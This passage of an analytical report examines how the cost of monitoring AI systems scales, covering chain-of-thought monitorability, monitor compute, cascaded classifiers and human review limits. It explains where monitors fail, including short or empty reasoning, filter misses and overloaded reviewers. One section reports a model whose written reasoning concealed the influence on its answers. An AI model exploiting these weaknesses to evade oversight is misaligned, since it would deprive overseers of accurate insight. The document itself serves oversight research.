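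Intervention tests need a more complicated procedure, because researchers first have to establish that the hint made a difference. They run the model 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it on each problem, and the monitor has to judge the results as well. Even then, chance can make a useless hint look effective. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by using 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem counts and the rest to calculate the score. With this correction, an apparent fall in monitorability during one training run turned out to be noise. A developer therefore has to pay for a lot of testing to find out whether a cheap monitor is good enough.

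### What a monitor gains by thinking longer

OpenAI tested many monitors on the same overseen model, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and monitors that were reasoning models did better when they thought for longer. In a separate test on the smaller o4-mini, thinking longer helped monitors more if they could read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts) than if they saw only its actions and answers.

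Detection rises with the monitor's compute, and it rises faster when the monitor can read the chain of thought. OpenAI describes these trends but doesn't fit a power law to them, so they don't provide a cost exponent.

The slope still matters for cost. Suppose that each doubling of a monitor's compute raises its score by s points, and that a new overseen model lowers the score by d points. The monitor then needs

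2^(d / s)

times as much compute to recover its old score. If the new model costs the monitor eight points, a slope of two points per doubling requires 16 times as much compute, but a slope of four points requires only four times as much. These numbers are hypothetical, and a real curve would flatten at some point, because more thinking can't recover evidence that isn't there.

### The monitorability tax

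A developer can also make the overseen model easier to monitor. Larger models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. OpenAI trained models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the performance of a larger model at low effort while being easier to monitor.

This takes more compute, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The company also uses the term for a small loss of capability, since the larger model would have achieved slightly more by using the same extra compute to think longer.

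Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and one with 20 billion needs 10,000 tokens to do equally well. At two operations per parameter per token, the larger model uses 2 × 10^14 operations and the smaller one 4 × 10^14. A monitor with 10 billion parameters has to read ten times as much from the smaller model, so it uses 2 × 10^14 operations instead of 2 × 10^13.

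| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the task | 2 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Compute for the monitor | 0.2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Total | 2.2 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^14 |
| Oversight share | 10% | 50% |

In this example, the task costs twice as much, but the total cost rises 2.7-fold. The oversight share rises fivefold because the same monitor now oversees a model a fifth as large. A higher share may therefore be a result of better oversight, not a sign that oversight is failing to scale.

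The size of the tax is uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models departed noticeably from the trend. The measure of capability covered only mathematics, science and programming. The comparison also leaves out waiting time.

A cheaper option is to ask the model a follow-up question after it has answered, such as whether it used a hint, and have the monitor read the reasoning behind the reply. This generally improved detection in OpenAI's preliminary tests, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. A developer would pay for the extra tokens only in cases that need a closer look.

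### When the overseen model writes less

A monitor doesn't need a complete record of the model's reasoning. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication. A monitor can still follow the calculation if it can fill in that step. But a monitor with less knowledge needs the overseen model to write down more. A cheap monitor's performance is therefore likely to drop most when a model's reasoning becomes shorter.

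OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how quickly monitorability can fall. In late 2025, OpenAI had found no meaningful loss of monitorability over two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. Astra, released in September 2026, scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning, both when the monitor read only the chain of thought and when it could see everything. OpenAI used an expensive monitor for these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol at a high level of reasoning effort.

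OpenAI attributes most of the fall to shorter chains of thought, which often leave out or weaken the evidence that the monitor needs. Some chains are empty or nearly empty. When both models wrote longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments but not in two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning read as if it had reached them independently. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them.

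Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, also reported in the system card, suggest that Astra writes less because it can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. Without any written reasoning, Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, meaning it could solve half of the problems that take a skilled person that long. Sol's time horizon was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

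OpenAI believes that monitorability fell because the model became more capable, but the commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that the fall is too large for that to be the whole explanation. One factor it cites is recurrent depth, a design feature that lets a model do more thinking without writing, though OpenAI considers its effect minimal. If capability is the cause, monitors will have less to read with each generation, and a developer will have to spend more on each check or accept worse detection. If design choices are the cause, the developer could reverse them, though the model would probably perform somewhat worse.

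### Training models to stay monitorable

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested whether training can make a model's chain of thought easier to monitor again after it has become harder to monitor. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to use shorter chains of thought. Another model then rated the chains for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output), two measures from Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. On GPQA Diamond, the combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

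The remedy was to reward chains of thought that make the model's output easier to predict. For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for chain i, with output oᵢ, is

rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) × Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))].

The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own chain than after the average chain. For instance, if a one-token answer has a probability of 80% after its own chain and 20% on average, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. The reward is zero for a chain that could have led to any answer. The training focuses on the least informative chains. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, which makes it harder to get a high reward by inventing a private code.

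The table shows how much of the lost rating this recovered and how much of the token saving remained. Both rounds of training used GPQA questions, so the other two tests show how well the effect carries over.

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 42% | 82% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 24% | 73% |

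On GPQA Diamond, the developer gives up a fifth of the token savings to recover more than half of the lost monitorability. The training uses extra compute only once. Reinforcement learning already produces several chains per prompt, but the model also has to score every output after every chain, or 64 scores for eight chains. The extra tokens add compute for as long as the model is in use, both for the overseen model that writes them and for the monitor that reads them.

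The ratings were already high, and a high rating for a chain of thought doesn't show that a monitor would catch a mistake. However, Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to models that had lost nothing, and monitors became better at predicting unsafe behaviour. These results suggest that a developer can choose, to some extent, how much useful information a monitor gets. The experiments don't show whether the cost of providing more information rises with N.

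### What deployed systems report

Developers have published few figures for the cost of oversight in everyday use. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers, are an exception. The first version, from early 2025, added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The second, from January 2026, adds about 1%. It screens every conversation with a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and uses very little compute, and sends only suspicious conversations to a classifier that uses more.

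According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", but it doesn't give a figure. The first layer of the monitoring system is designed to miss as little as possible. The system then ranks the problems it finds by urgency and pages the security team about the most urgent ones.

The cost of such a cascade depends mainly on how many cases get past the first filter. If the filter costs a share s₁ of the overseen model's compute, the second monitor costs s₂ for each case it examines, and the filter passes on a fraction e of all cases, then

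oversight share = s₁ + e × s₂.

With s₁ = 1%, s₂ = 50% and e = 2%, the share is 2%, compared with 50% if the expensive monitor checked everything. The saving reduces accuracy, because the second monitor doesn't check anything the filter misses. If each catches 95% of the misbehaviour that reaches it, together they catch only about 90%.

The fraction e may also change as models grow. If a new model's behaviour is harder to classify and the filter passes on 20% of cases, the share rises from 2% to 11%, even though neither monitor costs more to run. Human review also adds up. If one action in 10,000 needs six minutes of a person's time, ten million actions a day require 100 hours of daily review.

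These overheads say little about the cost exponent. Suppose that a developer reports an oversight share of S₁ for a model of size N₁ and S₂ for one of size N₂. If the method and the quality of oversight stayed the same, the exponent would be

a = 1 + log(S₂ / S₁) / log(N₂ / N₁).

The overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to 1% because Anthropic engineered a better method, so the fall can't be used to estimate how the cost of either method grows with N. If the model had grown tenfold in the meantime, these figures would give a ≈ −0.4, as if checking an action cost less the larger the model. The classifiers also look for a fixed set of dangerous topics, which may not get harder to recognise as the overseen model grows, whereas subtle sabotage in a million lines of code very likely does.

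Astra's tests have a similar limitation. OpenAI used a new model's predecessor as its monitor, which doesn't show that a much smaller monitor would have failed. If every generation did need a monitor that close to it in size, the exponent would be about 1. To measure the exponent, researchers would have to give the same tasks to several overseen models that differ only in size, and find the cheapest monitor that reaches a fixed score on each model. They could start with OpenAI's series of models for studying the monitorability tax.

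## Why do human overseers' costs not follow a smooth formula?

A developer can improve a weak AI monitor by using a larger model or letting the monitor think for longer, and the improvement is usually gradual. Human reviewers are less predictable. A reviewer who spends an extra hour on a code change may find the flaw or make no progress, depending on who they are, how much else they have to read and what they expect to find.

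### How fast demand could grow

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizons, the human task lengths at which they succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If human review took a fixed share of task length, the hours per task would grow in a year by a factor of

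2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10.

If review takes 10% as long as the task itself, a 27-hour task takes 2.7 hours to review. Two years later, the longest tasks would take 2,700 hours and each would need 270 hours of review, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Review time grows here because tasks get longer, which happens for many reasons besides the parameter count N.

The growth rate is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If doubling took 10% longer than 3.6 months, annual growth would still be about eightfold. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

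But a time horizon describes what a model can do on METR's tasks, whereas reviewers check the work people actually give it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Demand for review may therefore be growing by less than tenfold a year, but it is growing. In the public code of OpenAI's Codex, Epoch AI found a small but rising share of days on which one contributor merged code that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours to write without AI.

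Human review time need not be a fixed share of task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes evaluations of about 1,000 attempts at tasks that a program can score. Staff and automatic tools flag attempts that may involve cheating, and human reviewers check only those. Review time depends mainly on how many attempts are flagged, so a ten-hour task with no flagged attempts takes less human time than a ten-minute task with one.

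### What happens to review time in practice

Software is the best place to test the assumption that human overseers' costs follow a smooth formula, because code-hosting systems record when reviewers start, comment and approve. The measurements differ even on whether AI-written code takes more or less time to review than human-written code.

Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports Faros AI data on 22,000 developers. As their teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review time grew to more than five times its earlier length. Larridin cites LinearB data on 8.1 million pull requests, in which a quarter of the changes from AI agents waited at least 1,055 minutes for a reviewer to start, compared with 201 minutes for unassisted changes. These companies sell tools to engineering managers, so they have an interest in finding a bottleneck. Their figures also include time when nobody is reading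 the change.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that AI agents' pull requests spent less time in review than people's and attracted less discussion per line, although the gap in speed was narrowing. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests merged faster, but the difference was negligible and the agents' changes were shorter. Faster merging doesn't necessarily mean less work for the reviewer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code than when reviewing human-written code.

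One reason may be that reviews of agents' code tend to go one of two ways. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that some changes merge at once and others go through repeated failed revisions, whereas earlier research on changes written by people found a more gradual spread. Suppose 80% of changes take one minute to review and 20% take two hours. The average is about 25 minutes, although no review takes close to that time. If the share of two-hour reviews rises to 40%, the average nearly doubles, even if the changes are the same size as before.

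Many changes also get no visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories and found that 84% had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. People may have read some of these changes without commenting, so the true share without human oversight is probably lower.

### Thresholds of expertise

More time helps only a reviewer who knows enough to use it. The 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues contains an unplanned example. Five people had five minutes per question to answer questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Without help from a model, one person answered 89% correctly and the other four 49%. In a separate group of five that answered specialised exam questions, one person scored 84% and the others 57%. The researchers excluded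 both high scorers because they outperformed the model, and the experiment was about people who know less than the model they oversee. Two people are a very small sample, but everyone in the reading test had the same time limit, so the gap there came from skill.

METR hires skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience, but everyone who tried some of its tasks failed. For those tasks, METR has to estimate the human time instead of measuring it. These people might have succeeded eventually, but nobody can work out how long they would have needed from their times on easier tasks.

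A simple model of the cost of a judgment includes this threshold. If every reviewer i has an hourly rate wᵢ and needs hᵢ hours, then

cost = the smallest wᵢ × hᵢ among reviewers with enough expertise for the task.

The cost of human oversight rises slowly as tasks become harder, as long as the same reviewer can still do the work. When the tasks become too hard for that reviewer, the developer has to hire someone more expert, and the cost jumps to the new reviewer's rate. If nobody has enough expertise, the formula can't give a cost. These human limits resemble the plateaus that Engels and colleagues allowed for in overseers' ratings, except that a developer can't get past them by adding parameters.

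### Scarce experts: the case of STOC

When qualified reviewers are scarce, higher pay may not bring in more of them in time. Academic conferences are an extreme case, because their reviewers are mostly unpaid and authors expect a decision by a fixed date.

STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its *Explaining the New Policies* reports about 800 submissions for each of the 2025 and 2026 editions. For 2027, the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC has since listed 1,665. The organisers blame AI tools, which make it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem. The list doesn't show how many of the papers were written this way. Other conferences report similar growth. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, went from 12,000 submissions to 20,000 and then 60,000 in successive years.

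The STOC committee has 99 members and 13 weeks between the submission deadline and the decisions. Suppose each paper needs 20 hours of expert attention. Then 800 papers would take each member about 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work, and 1,665 papers would take about 340 hours, or more than eight weeks. Committee members can ask outside experts for help, but many of those experts also get requests from other conferences.

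STOC responded by changing the rules instead of asking for twice as much work. Nobody may author more than five submissions. Authors must give their names and make their papers public, which also lets reviewers use AI tools without breaking confidentiality. They must record a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

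The video moves some of the work from reviewers to authors and lets reviewers quickly reject papers whose authors don't understand them. It resembles the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI laboratories. But it tests the author's understanding rather than the theorem, so a correct and important proof could fail, and a wrong one could pass if its author speaks fluently. The work per paper may fall sharply at this point, but partly because the reviewers are answering an easier question.

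Open-source software projects have made similar rules. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes policies that allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it and take responsibility for the result. Projects with such policies tend to have longer exchanges during review, so these rules don't always save reviewers time.

### Less care per change

Reviewers who face more work than they can handle may also check each item less carefully. In the Faros data, the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI. Osmani points out that nobody decided to stop reviewing, and thinks reviewers couldn't keep up. Production incidents per pull request more than tripled, which could be due to worse code or worse review.

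One person may have a very large amount of work to oversee. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking the agents' work would have less than three minutes for each hour of agent time. Much of that time may produce nothing worth checking, but the researcher still has to find the parts that do.

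Shortening reviews can increase the time it takes to catch each flaw. Suppose one change in 100 contains a serious flaw. A reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each change and catches 80% of the flaws needs about 63 hours for every flaw caught. If the same reviewer spends ten minutes on each change and catches only 20%, each flaw caught takes about 83 hours, a third more, and four times as many flaws get through.

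These detection rates are hypothetical, and none of the studies of AI-written code isolates the effect of tiredness. Research on other kinds of automation gives the idea some support. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review which found that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, gets worse under a heavy mental load.

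### More research, more confidence

Reviewers can also spend more time on a question without becoming more accurate. In one of two experiments, Recchia and colleagues asked people to judge long answers from GPT-4 and let them search for evidence online. One group also received GPT-4's advice on how to check its claims. All the participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. After searching, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, and the advice gave no overall advantage.

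A developer who measured review quality by the reviewers' own confidence would wrongly conclude that extra hours of review had worked. Confirmation bias is one likely cause of this misplaced confidence, because people who expect the model to be right tend to notice evidence that it is.

The other experiment tested a remedy on 192 people recruited online. The questions were difficult for non-specialists, and GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. The remedy could still be worthwhile where a missed error is much more harmful than a false alarm, as with backdoors.

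### When experts disagree

Even experts may not give a developer a clear answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by an AI model. For each research question, four researchers separately scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal an estimated 53% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% when counting only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence.

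The final benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs whose scores differ by at least two points on a five-point scale. Human researchers match the labels on these pairs an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best AI model tested in August 2026, matched them 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, and almost all the models were statistically close to guessing.

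Disagreement is expensive because it takes many judgments to overcome. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and every expert independently identifies it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 53% corresponds to a p of about 62%, and agreement of 68% to a p of 80%. For a 95% chance that the majority is right, a developer would need about 43 experts at 53% agreement but only seven at 68%. As with the polls in noisy debates, the number of people needed rises steeply as opinion approaches an even split.

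The discussion therefore looks very worthwhile, but part of the improvement comes from excluding questions researchers were unsure about. A developer who has to decide one of those questions can't exclude it. The cost of resolving a disagreement also depends on its cause. Baig and colleagues found that some researchers had misread a proposal, which a short conversation can fix. Others disagreed about how well a technique would work. More discussion might never settle that, so the developer may have to run the experiment, and its cost has little to do with how long the proposal takes to read.

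AI judges can't yet take over much of this work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's latest tests, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models have improved fastest on tasks that a program can check, so human reviewers may spend a growing share of their time on questions on which people disagree.

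### When checking suddenly becomes cheap

Costs can also drop abruptly, especially in mathematics. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers (of positive whole numbers). In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this in a minute, and the check would take no longer if a model with ten trillion parameters had found the equation.

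Proofs are usually much harder to check than counterexamples, but a computer can check a formal proof, such as one in Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. The release also shows how errors can get through when people have to check an argument themselves. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others that day and made further corrections later in the month. A proof checker would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign.

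People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose a model proves that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. The proof may be correct, but a program that always returns an empty list also satisfies that statement. The statement must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. A reviewer can notice this omission by reading two lines, however long the proof is.

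Once a proof has been formalized, the time a person needs to oversee it depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not on the length of the proof or the size of the model. For statements of a fixed length and difficulty, the cost exponent for human hours is therefore zero. An expert who might have had to spend months on the proof before it was formalized may need only an hour with the statement afterwards.

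Formal proof applies only to work with a precise specification. A model could prove that a rewritten function gives the same outputs as the original, but not that a change is good for users, because that claim has no formal statement. Formal proofs could settle whether the theorems submitted to STOC are correct, but the committee would still have to decide which ones were interesting.

### Does AI assistance save human effort?

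In an encouraging early result from 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question an unreliable AI assistant scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without help.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those results and were less optimistic. On the exam questions, people who continued beyond one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But the pattern also fits people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, which requires no skill in oversight. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, as long as each can answer questions that the other can't. The benefit shrinks as the model becomes able to answer the questions that the person can.

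A review by Vaccaro and others covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. For the experiments from 2022 and 2023, the review found no overall effect in either direction. In the more recent trial by Carro and colleagues, debate made people more accurate, but still not far above guessing.

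A short calculation shows how the same reviewer can go from helpful to harmful. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability a. The reviewer overrules a fraction c of its wrong answers and a fraction f of its right ones. Review improves accuracy only if (1 − a) × c is greater than a × f, which means

a < c / (c + f).

If a reviewer catches 50% of a model's wrong answers (c) and overrules 2% of its right ones (f), review reduces errors only when the model is right less than about 96% of the time. The reviewer cuts the error rate from 25% to 14% for a model that is right 75% of the time, but raises it from 1% to about 2.5% for a model that is right 99% of the time. To reduce the second model's errors while still catching only half of them, the reviewer would have to overrule less than about 0.5% of its right answers. A developer may still want a review that raises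 the error rate if missing a backdoor does far more damage than rejecting a safe change.

These trials mostly measure accuracy, whereas a lower human cost would mean reaching the same accuracy in fewer hours. Evidence from AI companies comes closer to measuring human time, but it covers how much people steer the work, not how well they check it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. For tasks of two to four hours, The Rundown AI reports that agents' success rate without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, though researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. Fewer interventions save time while the agent is working, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the result, and that may take longer for a person who hasn't followed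 the work.

### Extrapolating from small models

Experimenters usually measure costs on small models and extend the trend to larger ones. The table shows how these forecasts can be wrong when the cost rises in steps. The figures are hypothetical, and each forecast extends a power law through the costs at the two previous sizes.

| Relative size of the overseen model | Who checks its work | Hours | Hourly rate | Actual cost | Forecast |
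|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generalist | 1 | $50 | $50 | |
| 10 | Generalist | 1.2 | $50 | $60 | |
| 100 | Generalist | 1.44 | $50 | $72 | $72 |
| 1,000 | Specialist | 4 | $300 | $1,200 | $86 |
| 10,000 | Specialist | 4.8 | $300 | $1,440 | $20,000 |
| 100,000 | Specialist, reading a formal statement | 0.5 | $300 | $150 | $1,728 |

The first three sizes fit a power law perfectly, with a cost exponent of about 0.08, which means the cost of human review barely rises with size. Extending that fit to the next size underestimates the cost by a factor of 14. Recalculating the exponent from the 100 and 1,000 rows gives 1.2, which overestimates the following cost by the same factor. More precise measurements of the small models wouldn't help, because they don't show the size at which the generalist will stop being able to follow the work.

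METR's data contain a real example of an uneven relationship, though for doing tasks rather than checking them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take people with how difficult they are for 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but it rises steadily with longer ones. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length. Someone who tested only tasks of two to 30 minutes would conclude that length barely affects difficulty.

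Across a large and varied workload, total spending may rise quite smoothly even though the cost of overseeing each kind of task jumps, if different kinds start to need a specialist at different model sizes. A formula fitted to the total could then be good enough to plan next year's budget. It would fail if many kinds of task began to need specialists at once, for instance because a new model wrote all its code in a style that generalists couldn't follow. A developer can look for such a jump in advance by planting known flaws in work harder than reviewers normally see and finding the point at which extra time no longer helps them catch the flaws.
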